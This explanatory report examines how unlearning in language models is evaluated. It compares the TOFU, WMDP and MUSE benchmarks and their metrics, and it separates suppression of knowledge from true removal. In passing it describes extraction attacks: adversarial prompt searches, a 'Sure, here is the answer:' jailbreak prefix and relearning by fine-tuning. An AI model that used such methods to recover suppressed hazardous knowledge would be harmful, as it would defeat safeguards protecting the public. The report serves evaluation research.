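# How Reliable Are Measures of Knowledge Removal in Small Language Models?

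## What an unlearning evaluation is meant to show

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge. Language models pick up facts as they learn to predict text, and people want some of those facts removed for different reasons. European privacy law gives individuals a right to have their data deleted, and authors and newspapers have sued over copyrighted text in training data. Some knowledge is also dangerous, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes work on algorithms that suppress abilities related to biological threats.

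Retraining a large model without the unwanted data is the obvious remedy but costs far too much, so researchers instead adjust the finished model's weights (the numbers set by training), usually with a short stretch of further training. They then have to check whether the adjustment worked, and *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) lists the difficulty of verifying success among the concerns that limit what unlearning can do.

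An unlearning evaluation uses two sets of data or questions. The forget set represents the knowledge the model should lose, and the retain set contains material on which it should perform as well as before. An evaluator needs both, because a model that answers everything with gibberish also gives none of the answers it was meant to forget.

### The retain-only model

Unlearning should lower the score on the forget set to that of a retain-only model, which is trained the same way but without the forget set. That score may not be zero. Many papers call the retain-only model the retrained model.

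Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set out the strict definition. Let D be the training data, F the forget set and R everything in D except F. Training involves chance, so training on R yields a spread of possible models and not a single one. Unlearning is exact when the models it produces have the same distribution as the models that training on R would produce. Large models rarely allow that, and the usual relaxation is

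Dist( L(unlearned), L(trained on R) ) ≤ τ

where L stands for the distribution of the resulting models, Dist for some measure of distance and τ for the gap one is willing to tolerate. The distance may compare weights, or it may compare behaviour on a chosen set of prompts. One popular version borrows from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation reveals about any single record. For every set of possible outcomes, the probability under one procedure may exceed the probability under the other by no more than a factor e^ε plus a small δ. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, note that such a guarantee is hard to verify after the fact. What an evaluator can do is train one or more retain-only models and compare scores.

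A retain-only model often scores above zero on the forget set, because it may have read the same fact in a document outside that set or may give a wrong answer that shares words with the right one. A method that makes the model refuse every question in the forget set moves it away from this reference, even though its score appears to improve. Pushing a score past the retain-only model's value is called over-unlearning. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *MUSE* why it can do harm. Suppose a hospital removes one patient's record from a diagnostic model. If the model then assigns that record a much lower probability than comparable records it never saw, an observer can infer that the record was once in the training data, and so link the patient to the disease.

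The definition can also require removing more than the specific content of the forget set. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model, and who must now remove its influence. Making the developer's model fail on those particular problems is easy. But if the data made it better at mathematics in general, a retain-only model would lack that improvement, and so should a properly unlearned model. A test made only of questions from the forget set would not show whether the improvement remained.

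Whether an evaluator can build the retain-only model depends on when the original model learned the knowledge. Language models are first pretrained at length on a huge body of text, then fine-tuned in shorter rounds on smaller datasets. If the model learned the knowledge in fine-tuning, the evaluator fine-tunes the same pretrained model twice, once on all the fine-tuning data and once without the forget set. The second copy is the reference, and it requires one more short training run.

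For knowledge from pretraining, the same step means repeating the pretraining, which *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) describes as computationally intractable for large language models. Developers also often disclose their pretraining text only in part or not at all, as *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) points out. Even with the full text, someone would have to search trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) for every passage that contains the unwanted fact.

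Researchers disagree about what to do when retraining is impractical. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, conclude that the retrained model cannot serve as a direct reference for large language models. They restate the goal as a model that no longer memorizes the forget set and preserves everything else. Yoon and colleagues reply that the difficulty of retraining does not change what a claim of removal means. If the proper reference is unavailable, they want authors to name a substitute and say what it approximates, or to call the work something other than unlearning. Their substitutes include a retrain of the fine-tuning stage alone, a retraining study at smaller scale, and the strongest checkpoint from before the data was introduced.

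Qiu and colleagues fairly describe the situation of someone with a very large model, but the excuse is much weaker for a model with a billion parameters.

### Three claims behind one low score

Suppose the score on the forget set has dropped. A reader may take this to mean any of the following:

1. The model no longer gives the answer.
2. Nobody can draw the answer out of it.
3. The weights no longer hold the knowledge.

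The first claim is about what the model outputs when it is asked in one way. A low score supports this claim directly, but a model can also stop answering because it has learned to refuse or because the edit has broken its ability to handle the format.

The second claim concerns everyone who might try to recover the knowledge and the tools they might use. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes an ideal in which the unwanted behaviour does not return under extraction attacks, in new situations such as a foreign language, or after small amounts of fine-tuning. Evidence for this claim covers only the attacks that someone has tried.

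For the third claim, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind offer a usable standard in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025): restoring the capability should be about as hard as creating it in a model that never had it. This standard distinguishes removal from suppression, where the knowledge is still in the weights but does not show in ordinary answers. Fine-tuning is more relevant to this claim than to the second, because an attacker who retrains the model is no longer just asking it questions. If the knowledge comes back much faster than a model without it could learn it, it was probably never removed. Shah and colleagues say it is contested whether any of the published methods they discuss truly removes knowledge from weights.

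A single paper can support one of these claims without supporting another. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) applied their own method, RMU, to the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr-7B. In support of the first claim, the model's accuracy on four-choice questions about hazardous biology fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%.

For the second, they trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations to test whether the right answer could still be recovered from them. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for prompts that break a model's defences. The search succeeded in fewer than 50 steps on an ordinary 34-billion-parameter model, but had produced only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500 steps. This result is encouraging, though the search covered only one prompt from biology and one from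 cybersecurity.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned an unlearned 7-billion-parameter model on the cybersecurity forget set, and its performance recovered. The plotted result comes from the first version of their method. They write that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". The fine-tuning run does not settle the third claim on its own, because training on the forget set would also teach the material to a model that had never known it. To settle it, one would need to know how fast such a model learns.

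Which claim matters depends on who will have the model's weights. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers and shows users only the output, suppression that survives determined questioning is enough, and Shah and colleagues accept partial suppression in that case. If anyone can download the weights, the third claim is the one that matters, and a forget-set score supports it least.

### TOFU, WMDP and MUSE

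Three benchmarks provide much of the evidence about unlearning in language models. They differ most in whether their scores are based on a comparison with a retain-only model.

TOFU is the cleanest of these benchmarks. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, 4,000 in all. The evaluator fine-tunes a model on the whole set and then tries to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors, giving forget sets of 40, 200 or 400 questions (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). Because the authors do not exist, the model can only have learned about them from fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on just the remaining authors gives a true retain-only model. The evaluator measures how far the damage spreads with questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general world facts.

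Invented facts can still be guessable, however. In a trial version with 50 authors, most were born between 1970 and 1980, and their book titles often used the words "echoes" and "whispers". A model that had never been trained on these authors could have got some questions right by following the pattern. Maini and colleagues therefore set each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and other attributes before generating the text. They built the comparison with the retain-only model into their main forgetting score, but Yoon and colleagues found later papers that use TOFU without that comparison and count a missing answer as success. The first thing to check in a TOFU result is whether it includes the comparison.

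WMDP covers knowledge that real models pick up in pretraining. It has 3,668 four-choice questions written by specialists: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. To avoid publishing dangerous information, Li and colleagues chose questions about precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, so the benchmark is a deliberate proxy for that knowledge. The unlearning method trains on separate forget sets rather than on the questions. The biology forget set is a collection of the scientific papers that the question writers worked from, and the cybersecurity set is text from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn the chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

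No defined part of the training data corresponds to the WMDP questions, so no retain-only model exists for WMDP, and Yoon and colleagues class it as a measure of capability suppression. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. That inference is reasonable if the low score results from ordinary training, but it is much less safe for models edited to lower their scores, which are the only models that unlearning evaluations test.

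MUSE falls between the two. Lee and colleagues use running text from BBC news articles published after August 2023 and from the Harry Potter books. The news forget set has about 0.8 million tokens, and the news retain set has 1.6 million. They give the size of the books forget set as 1.1 million tokens in one place and 3.3 million in another, so anyone reproducing the work should count the tokens themselves. The books retain set consists of fan-written encyclopedia articles about the same stories, so a retain-only model will and should know a good deal about Harry Potter.

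MUSE has six criteria. Three reflect the data owner's interests, namely that the model should not reproduce the text word for word, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was trained on it. The other three reflect the deployer's interests, namely that the model should stay useful and the method should handle both large forget sets and successive requests. Lee and colleagues train a reference model, but as Yoon and colleagues observe, only the privacy criterion is scored against it. On the two memorization criteria, a lower score counts as better, which encourages over-unlearning.

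### The methods under test

Most of the methods that appear in comparisons build on gradient ascent, which is ordinary training run backwards: each step makes the forget-set text less likely. Left alone, it tends to ruin the model. The common methods are:

- Gradient difference runs gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set at the same time.
- NPO (negative preference optimization) treats the forget-set answers as rejected ones and lowers their probability without letting the model stray too far from the original.
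- SimNPO is a variant of NPO that corrects for the length of the answer.
- RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) scrambles the model's internal activations on forget-set text and holds them near their old values on other text.

The first three lower the probability of particular strings, and several common metrics measure that same probability. Yoon and colleagues warn that this makes evaluation circular, because "better unlearning" comes to mean more reliable suppression on the benchmark's own prompts.

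### Why small models, and what they cost the evaluator

In this report, a small model is one with about 3 billion parameters or fewer, a cutoff chosen for convenience. The original WMDP experiments used models with 7 billion parameters or more, and the original MUSE experiments used models with 7 billion, so anyone who repeats them on a small model is working outside the range of sizes originally tested.

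Small models are attractive mostly because they take less compute to train. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of text, so seven runs on a 1-billion-parameter model take about as much compute as one on a 7-billion-parameter model. Evaluators need many runs, which are practical on small models. For example, using TOFU's three forget sets with five random seeds for each model requires five starting models and fifteen retain-only models, or twenty fine-tuning runs before any unlearning begins.

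Small models can also be trained from scratch, which is rarely possible with large ones. A researcher who controls the pretraining text can leave out chosen documents to get a retain-only model for pretraining knowledge. Yoon and colleagues accept smaller-scale retraining as a substitute for the missing reference at large scale, but a billion-parameter model may not store and lose facts the way a model a hundred times its size does.

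Small models have little knowledge to remove. Even Zephyr-7B, before any unlearning, answered only 44.0% of the WMDP cybersecurity questions correctly, 19 points above guessing, and smaller models generally start lower. An evaluator can teach the model the facts first, as in TOFU. This ensures that there is something to forget, but *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* notes that the extra training also changes what the model knew before. Facts learned in a brief fine-tuning may also be easier to remove than facts seen in many forms during pretraining, so a method could succeed on the taught facts and fail on the knowledge people want removed.

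## Choosing a score: how the common metrics are computed

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so an evaluator can score a removal by computing the probability of a text chosen beforehand. The evaluator can also let the model write an answer and compare it with the correct one. Some scores then compare the result with the same measurement on a retain-only model. Scores based on different measurements can give conflicting results for the same model, even on a single question.

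Take an invented author in the style of TOFU. The question is "What does Mara Lindqvist's mother do?" and the correct answer is "Mara Lindqvist's mother is a beekeeper." Count each word as one token, so the answer has six. Suppose that three models all give each of the first five words a probability of 0.9, once the words before it are in place. They differ only in the last word:

| Last word | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Retain-only model |
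|---|---|---|---|
| beekeeper | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| teacher | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| dentist, baker, pilot, plumber, violinist (each) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The retain-only model was not trained on any text about Lindqvist, and "teacher" is its most likely answer. Unlearning has made "beekeeper" far less likely than "teacher", but still five times as likely as it is in the retain-only model. These probabilities are made up.

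### The probability of a fixed answer

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long answers get smaller values than short ones. Maini and colleagues correct for this by taking the n-th root, where n is the number of tokens in the answer:

length-normalised probability = P(answer | question)^(1/n)

For the beekeeper sentence, the result is 0.90 before unlearning, 0.56 after it and 0.43 for the retain-only model. The retain-only model scores well above zero because five of the six words carry no information about the job. An evaluator who expected a model without this knowledge to score near zero would over-unlearn, continuing to lower the unlearned model's score after it had fallen below 0.43.

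Loss is the same quantity on a different scale:

loss = −(1/n) × (sum of ln p over the n tokens)

The length-normalised probability equals e^(−loss), so loss rises as the model loses knowledge. The three models have losses of 0.11, 0.59 and 0.86 on the beekeeper sentence. Evaluators often compute loss on running text, such as encyclopedia articles about the unwanted subject, so that they don't have to write questions. The loss expected without the knowledge varies from text to text, because every text contains grammar and common words that any model can predict, so evaluators can only measure it on a model trained without the forget set.

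### The answer the model writes

ROUGE-L recall compares the model's own answer with the correct one. The evaluator lets the model take its most probable token at every step, which is called greedy decoding, and then finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps:

ROUGE-L recall = (words in that series) / (words in the correct answer)

After unlearning, the model writes "Mara Lindqvist's mother is a teacher." Five of the six words match, so it scores 0.83 even though the job is wrong. The retain-only model writes the same sentence and gets the same score. Real models also score well above zero before training on TOFU. In Maini and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on TOFU samples at that stage, and the smaller Phi-1.5 scored 0.44. A retain-only model should score higher still, because it learns the style of TOFU's answers from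 the remaining authors.

How much this matters depends on the benchmark. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library that runs TOFU, MUSE and WMDP with a common set of metrics. The paper points out that MUSE's questions typically have one-word answers, while TOFU's answers are wordy, so on TOFU a ROUGE score may reflect the sentence template more than the fact.

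Exact memorization also counts matches, but it puts the model back on track after every mistake. At each position the evaluator supplies the question and the correct tokens so far, and checks whether the model's most probable next token is the correct one:

exact memorization = (positions where it is correct) / n

The unlearned model and the retain-only model both score 5/6, or 0.83. In longer answers, exact memorization and ROUGE can differ a lot, because one early error in a freely written answer can change the rest of the sentence.

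Extraction strength measures how much of the answer the evaluator has to give away before the model completes the rest without error. If k is the smallest number of opening tokens that suffices, then

extraction strength = 1 − k/n

Before unlearning, the model gives the full answer without being supplied any of its words, so k is 0 and the score is 1. After unlearning, it wrongly ends the answer with "teacher" even when given the first five words, so the evaluator must supply all six and the score is 0. The retain-only model also scores 0.

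That zero depends on where the fact appears in the sentence. If the correct answer were "Beekeeping is Mara Lindqvist's mother's job," a model that knows nothing about Lindqvist could complete the last five words from the question once the evaluator had supplied the first, and it would score 0.83. Extraction strength therefore has to be compared with a retain-only value, just as ROUGE does. The formula that Dorna and colleagues print also pairs the tokens before position k with the tokens after it, leaving out token k itself. Anyone reproducing their figures should check how the code treats that token, since one token in a six-token answer changes the score by 0.17.

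An evaluator can also use the same score with a different prompt. Dorna and colleagues compute a "jailbreak" version of ROUGE by adding "Sure, here is the answer:" to the prompt. This tests one simple way to get around a refusal.

### Right answers against wrong ones

For a multiple-choice test the evaluator reads the probability of each option and takes the most probable one as the model's choice:

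accuracy = (questions on which the correct option has the highest probability) / (all questions)

To score a multiple-choice question, some evaluators compare the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters, while others compare the probabilities of the options' full text, correcting for length when the options differ in length. The model doesn't have to write an answer, so one that refuses every question in conversation can still score well. A model without the knowledge should score at chance, which is 25% with four options, unless the wording of the options gives the answer away.

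With the options beekeeper, dentist, baker and pilot, the unlearned model gets the Lindqvist question right, because it gives the correct option a probability of 0.05 and each of the others 0.01. If "teacher" replaces "pilot", it gets the question wrong. Accuracy also ignores how much more probable the correct option is than the others. For their questions about real authors and world facts, Maini and colleagues account for this margin by dividing the probability of the correct option by the total over all options. With the first set of options, the unlearned model scores 0.05/0.08, or 0.63, and the retain-only model scores exactly 0.25.

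The truth ratio uses the same comparison without showing the options to the model. For each TOFU question, GPT-4 wrote a rewording of the correct answer and five wrong answers built on the same template. Maini and colleagues use the rewording because fine-tuning may inflate the probability of the exact sentence the model was trained on. They define

truth ratio = (average of the wrong answers' length-normalised probabilities) / (length-normalised probability of the reworded correct answer)

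In this example, the reworded answer is "Lindqvist's mother works as a beekeeper", the wrong answers replace "beekeeper" with each of the five other jobs, and the probabilities are the same as before. The truth ratio is 0.47 before unlearning, 0.76 after it and 1.00 for the retain-only model, which gives all six jobs the same probability. The length correction makes the difference look small. The unlearned model gives "beekeeper" five times the probability of any wrong job, yet its ratio is only about a quarter below 1. In a twenty-word answer with one word changed, the same fivefold difference would give a ratio of 0.92.

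Papers use three different definitions of the truth ratio, so it matters which one a paper used. Dorna and colleagues divide the probability of the right answer by the sum of the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, so that the score rises with knowledge and 0.5 means no preference. Their formula shows no length correction. On the Lindqvist question, the unlearned model would get 0.83 from raw probabilities and 0.57 from length-normalised ones. They also describe TOFU's own version as the smaller of right-over-wrong and wrong-over-right, which can never exceed 1. The formula in Maini and colleagues' paper is different, and gives a value above 1 for an over-unlearned model that has come to favour the wrong answers. The version Dorna and colleagues attribute to TOFU gives such a model a value below 1, just as it does for a model that still has the knowledge.

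Here are the results for the Lindqvist question together:

| Score | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Retain-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised probability | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Exact memorization | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Extraction strength | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Four options (beekeeper, dentist, baker, pilot) | right | right | four-way tie |
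| Truth ratio, as in TOFU | 0.47 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

The removal looks complete when measured by extraction strength, but the four-option question shows no apparent change. ROUGE, exact memorization and extraction strength depend only on the most probable word, which is "teacher" in both of the last two columns. The other scores depend on how much probability is left on "beekeeper". Maini and colleagues found in real runs that ROUGE could fall while the probability of the correct answer did not. They note that the opposite can also happen, because the correct answer may lose probability and still be the most likely one, which keeps ROUGE high.

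### Comparison with a retain-only model

Maini and colleagues call their main forgetting score forget quality. The evaluator computes the truth ratio of every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the retain-only model. The 1% forget set gives 40 values for each. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the two collections. For any threshold t, let F(t) be the share of values at or below t. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

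D = max over t of | F_unlearned(t) − F_retain-only(t) |

Forget quality is the p-value of D, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if both collections came from the same distribution. A high p-value is good because it means the test did not detect a difference between the models. Maini and colleagues use the customary threshold of 0.05. No single value identifies a model that lacks the knowledge, since a second retain-only model could score almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

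To show that the test works, Maini and colleagues compared a Llama-2-7B trained on all of TOFU with one trained on 90% of it. On the missing 10%, the p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. They also compared Llama-2-7B with Phi-1.5, both trained on the same 90%, and the p-value on that 90% was 0.90. They chose the truth ratio over plain probability because two retain-only models trained with different seeds may assign different probabilities to the same answer. The test does not pair the values by question, so a model with the right overall distribution of truth ratios would pass even if the values belonged to the wrong questions.

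Membership inference tests whether a text was in the training data. It compares the forget set with held-out texts of the same kind that the model never saw. The simplest version, LOSS, uses each text's loss as its score. The result is an AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen forget text has a lower loss than a randomly chosen held-out text. A model that never saw the forget set should have an AUC of 0.5. A higher value means that the forget texts still look familiar, while a value well below 0.5 means that they look suspiciously unfamiliar, like the patient record in the hospital example. Among other versions, Min-K uses only the least probable tokens of each text, and ZLib compares the loss with how well the text compresses.

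The value of 0.5 holds only if the two sets differ in nothing but membership. News articles from different months differ in topic, and a model can find one month easier to predict than the other without having read either. MUSE's privacy leakage score corrects for this with a retain-only model:

privacy leakage = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retain-only model) / AUC of retain-only model

If the retain-only model has an AUC of 0.55 and the unlearned model has 0.66, the leakage is 0.2. The target is zero, and a large positive or negative value is a failure. TOFU came without suitable held-out authors, so Dorna and colleagues generated new ones with the same prompts and version of GPT-4. They argue that matched held-out data and a retain-only model are rarely available outside a benchmark. They therefore did not use privacy scores to tune the unlearning methods they compared.

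### Scores for what should remain

Evaluators can also apply most of these formulas to the retain set, where they hope for the opposite result. TOFU combines nine numbers into a score called model utility: probability, ROUGE and truth ratio, each measured on the remaining invented authors, on real authors and on world facts. It replaces each truth ratio with 1 minus its value, or with zero if the result is negative, so that higher is better for all nine numbers. Maini and colleagues take the harmonic mean, which one low number can reduce sharply. For example, eight values of 0.8 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.72 but a harmonic mean of 0.30.

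Model utility leaves out the forget set, so Dorna and colleagues also use a classifier to score how much the model's answers to forget-set questions resemble gibberish.

### How the reference answer changes the result

Probability, ROUGE, extraction strength and the truth ratio all depend on a reference answer, the string that the evaluator treats as correct. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of reference answer matters. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which is much larger than a small model, on all of TOFU and ran gradient ascent on the 1% forget set. They then computed forget quality with TOFU's reworded answers and again with the original sentences. They report forget quality as the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so 0 is the best possible result.

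The unlearned model's forget quality was −5.03 with the reworded answers, up from −20.73 before unlearning, but −31.05 with the original sentences. The scores differ because the unlearned model's losses on individual answers were similar to the retain-only model's for the reworded answers but still very low for the original sentences. When the researchers asked about the jobs of one invented author's parents, the unlearned model answered "florist" and "game developer" in exactly the words of the training data. The score also dropped with the original sentences when they unlearned 10% of TOFU.

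Cho and colleagues conclude that forget quality can give false confidence. That is fair if someone reads the rise from −20.73 to −5.03 as success, but −5.03 corresponds to a p-value of about 1 in 100,000, so the model failed the 0.05 threshold with either set of answers. The figure of −31.05 also needs checking, although the verbatim answers are strong evidence without it. An exact two-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on 40 values against 40 cannot give a p-value below about 2 × 10⁻²³, so the figure must come from an approximation or from more than one value per question.

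Original and paraphrased reference answers suit different purposes. An author who wants a text removed cares about the original sentences, because a low probability on a paraphrase doesn't help if the model still recites the book. Someone who wants a fact removed cares more about rewordings. Questions can also be reworded. TOFU tests a model with the same questions it was trained on, but Dorna and colleagues switched to paraphrased questions because they were concerned that the originals inflate the scores. Small models take little compute to evaluate, so an evaluator can report results for both the original and the reworded text.

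Cho and colleagues propose a score, FADE, that needs no reference answer. For each question it draws 100 answers from the unlearned model and 100 from the retain-only model, and checks how probable each model finds the other's answers:

FADE = average of ln( P_retain-only / P_unlearned ) over the retain-only model's answers + average of ln( P_unlearned / P_retain-only ) over the unlearned model's answers

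Two identical models get a FADE score of 0, and the score has no upper limit. Because retraining is random, Cho and colleagues also computed FADE between retain-only models trained with three different seeds and used the result as the practical target. None of the five unlearning methods they tried came close to it. Gradient ascent and gradient difference moved the model further from the target as unlearning went on.

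One of their examples asked about the job of an invented author's father, and one retain-only model's top answer was that he is a professional videographer. The loss on that sentence, summed over its tokens, was 1.2 in that model and 2.8 and 6.4 in two other retain-only models. It was 25.1 after NPO and 1,856 after gradient ascent, which left a model that repeated the word "narratives". A model without the knowledge spreads its probability over plausible jobs, but the unlearned models no longer did.

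The test used the same learning rate and five passes over the data for every method, so some of these models may have trained for too long. FADE also penalises refusals heavily, because a retain-only model guesses instead of refusing.

### Loss as the score for models trained from scratch

Researchers who train a model from scratch usually have the budget for only a very small one. Such a model may answer hard four-choice questions at chance level even before any knowledge is removed, so removal cannot meaningfully lower its accuracy. Loss is still informative, because even a weak model predicts biology text better after training on biology. Loss is also measured at every token of a test article, whereas a multiple-choice question gives only one right or wrong answer.

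Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made this choice because they judged their models, with 64 million and 254 million parameters, too small for meaningful results on tests such as WMDP. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking, reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject during training. Text labelled as belonging to that subject can change only the reserved part, which the researchers set to zero after training.

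In their first experiment, they trained the 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and then removed the Spanish. The forget score was the loss on held-out Spanish stories, and the retain score was the loss on held-out English ones. Before measuring either loss, they gave every model one adjustable number for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary and trained these numbers on both languages, with English weighted 100 times as heavily. Setting part of a network to zero can inflate the loss by pushing some tokens to extremely low probabilities. The calibration makes the test stricter because it removes any part of the rise that such a simple adjustment can undo.

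They also used loss to measure leakage, this time without the calibration. With 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabeled, the model after removal had the same Spanish loss as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. Leakage is the ratio of 965,000 to 144 million, a little under 0.007.

For the second experiment, they trained the 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and removed biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. The score was again the calibrated loss on held-out articles, averaged over three runs, with separate test sets for biology, for neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry, and for general topics. A few tokens becoming extremely improbable can raise the average loss, so they also plotted the loss for each token and found that the increase was spread broadly over the biology text.

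Shilov and colleagues note that differences in loss are hard to interpret, because lowering it from 10 to 9 takes far less training than lowering it from 3 to 2. They trained four ordinary models of different sizes, fitted a curve of loss against compute, and used it to convert each loss into the compute an ordinary model would need to reach it. An ordinary model would reach the biology loss measured after Selective Gradient Masking with 99% less compute than the full training run. For a model trained without the articles labelled as biology, the reduction was 95%. That model is the natural reference, but an imperfect one, because articles on other subjects also contain some biology.

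Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, build a similar translation into their main score. Their method adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject, and switching a module off removes its subject. They record the validation loss of an ordinary model throughout its training and fit a curve to it. The compute ratio of an edited model on a given subject is

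compute ratio = (training step at which the ordinary model had the edited model's loss) / (training step that corresponds to the ordinary model's final loss)

If the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps and had the edited model's loss at step 4,000, the compute ratio is 0.4. The theoretical ideal for a removed subject is 0, but models never trained on the subject have scored much higher. In one experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 26 million parameters on children's stories sorted by topic. Models trained without a topic had an average compute ratio of 0.78 on it, because a story about aliens shares most of its language with other stories. The modular method's score of 0.77 almost matches this real reference, though it would look like a failure against a target of 0.

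DEMix, a third method in that comparison, scored 0.26 on the removed topics and 0.25 on the ordinary stories it was supposed to keep. Its forget score was low because the model had learned little overall.

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on web text, code and scientific papers. The removable subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A model's loss on a virology paper depends partly on whether its training data included text in the format of scientific papers, so the researchers added general papers, processed in the same way, to every model's training data. They also computed each compute ratio again after fine-tuning the model on 512 passages from the removed subject.

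Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the compute ratio of the filtered models on the removed subjects fell as model size increased. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models improve on any subject mostly by learning general language, which they can also learn from text on other subjects. If so, each model size needs its own reference value.

Both teams present loss as a stand-in for ability. Shilov and colleagues say loss may not reflect performance on actual tasks and does not conclusively show that a dangerous capability is gone.

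### What each score needs

The numbers in the table's final column refer to the three claims set out earlier, about (1) the model's answers, (2) what anyone can extract from it and (3) what its weights hold. A bad result can count against several claims, because a model that still ranks the correct answer first still contains the knowledge, and the knowledge is not well hidden. A good result supports much less, and none of these scores can establish the third claim without a relearning test.

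| Score | Retain-only model | Held-out data | Answer options | Claims it can bear on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | Not needed if chance level is a fair reference | No | Yes | Supports 1 for this format; above chance, counts against 2 and 3 |
| Length-normalised probability | Needed to interpret the value | No | No | Supports 1; above the retain-only value, counts against 2 and 3 |
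| ROUGE-L recall | Needed to interpret the value | No | No | Supports 1 |
| Exact memorization | Needed to interpret the value | No | No | Supports 1 |
| Extraction strength | Needed to interpret the value | No | No | Supports 1, and 2 against an attacker who supplies the start of the answer |
| Truth ratio | Useful; 1 is the rough reference in TOFU's version | No | Reworded and wrong answers | Can count against 2 and 3 when the model no longer gives the answer |
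| Forget quality | Required | No | Reworded and wrong answers | A low p-value counts against 3, or shows over-unlearning |
| Membership-inference AUC | Not needed if the held-out texts match well | Required | No | Above 0.5, counts against 3 |
| Privacy leakage | Required | Required | No | Far from zero, counts against 3 or shows over-unlearning |
| FADE | Required | No | No | A high value shows a mismatch with the retain-only model, from leftover knowledge or from damage |
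| Loss on forget text | Needed to interpret the value | Unseen text on the same subject | No | Below the retain-only value, counts against 3 |
| Compute ratio | Needed to interpret the value, along with an ordinary model's training curve | Unseen text on the same subject | No | Above the retain-only value, counts against 3 |

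## Testing a metric on models whose knowledge is known

When two metrics give conflicting scores for an unlearned model, there is usually no way to tell which is right, because nobody knows what the model still contains. Dorna and colleagues avoided this problem by training some models on a chosen set of facts and others without it, so they knew which models had the knowledge. A metric that does not separate these two groups is unlikely to be useful on harder cases.

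The study tested 12 metrics on Llama-3.2-1B, using TOFU's 10% forget set. It measured each metric's faithfulness, which is how well its values separate models that have the knowledge from models that never had it, and its robustness, which is how well its result holds up after the model is changed.

### Sixty models, half of them with the facts

Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models with the forget-set information and 30 without it. Each group used three versions of the training data:

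| With the facts | Without the facts |
|---|---|
| All of TOFU | The 180 remaining authors |
| TOFU, with reworded answers for the 20 forget-set authors | The remaining authors, plus the forget-set questions with wrong answers |
| TOFU, with biographies of the 20 forget-set authors in place of their questions | The remaining authors, plus biographies of celebrities |

They trained models on each of the three versions at five learning rates and saved every model after five and ten passes over the data, which gives 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 models per group.

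The different versions make it harder for a metric to do well for the wrong reason. Models trained on wrong answers have learned the forget-set questions and the style of the answers, but not the facts. Models trained on biographies have learned the facts, but never as answers to questions. A metric that mostly measures familiarity with TOFU's sentences will mistake each of these two kinds of model for the other.

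The researchers put every metric on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher values for more knowledge. Faithfulness is then the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the same quantity that membership inference uses for texts, but applied here to whole models:

faithfulness = probability that a random model with the facts scores higher than a random model without them

Ties count as half. With 30 models in each group, there are 900 pairs to compare.

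ROUGE had a faithfulness of 0.79. This means that if someone picks one model from each group and guesses that the one with the higher ROUGE score was trained on the facts, the guess will be right about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The truth ratio had a faithfulness of 0.95, and the probability of the reworded answer had a faithfulness of 0.71.

ROUGE's errors are unsurprising after the beekeeper example, where a sentence with the wrong job still scored 0.83. The low value for paraphrased probability is harder to explain. One plausible reason is that the learning rate and the number of passes affect a model's overall confidence, which changes the probability of any fixed string. The truth ratio compares right and wrong answers within the same model, so much of that variation cancels out.

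With only thirty models per group, a standard approximation gives a standard error of about 0.06 for an AUC of 0.79 and about 0.03 for an AUC of 0.95. These standard errors are too low because the approximation treats all the models as independent, and the two saved copies from each training run are not. The truth ratio is probably more faithful than ROUGE in this setting, but the difference between an AUC of 0.93 and one of 0.92 is too small to justify choosing one metric over another.

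### Altering unlearned models and measuring again

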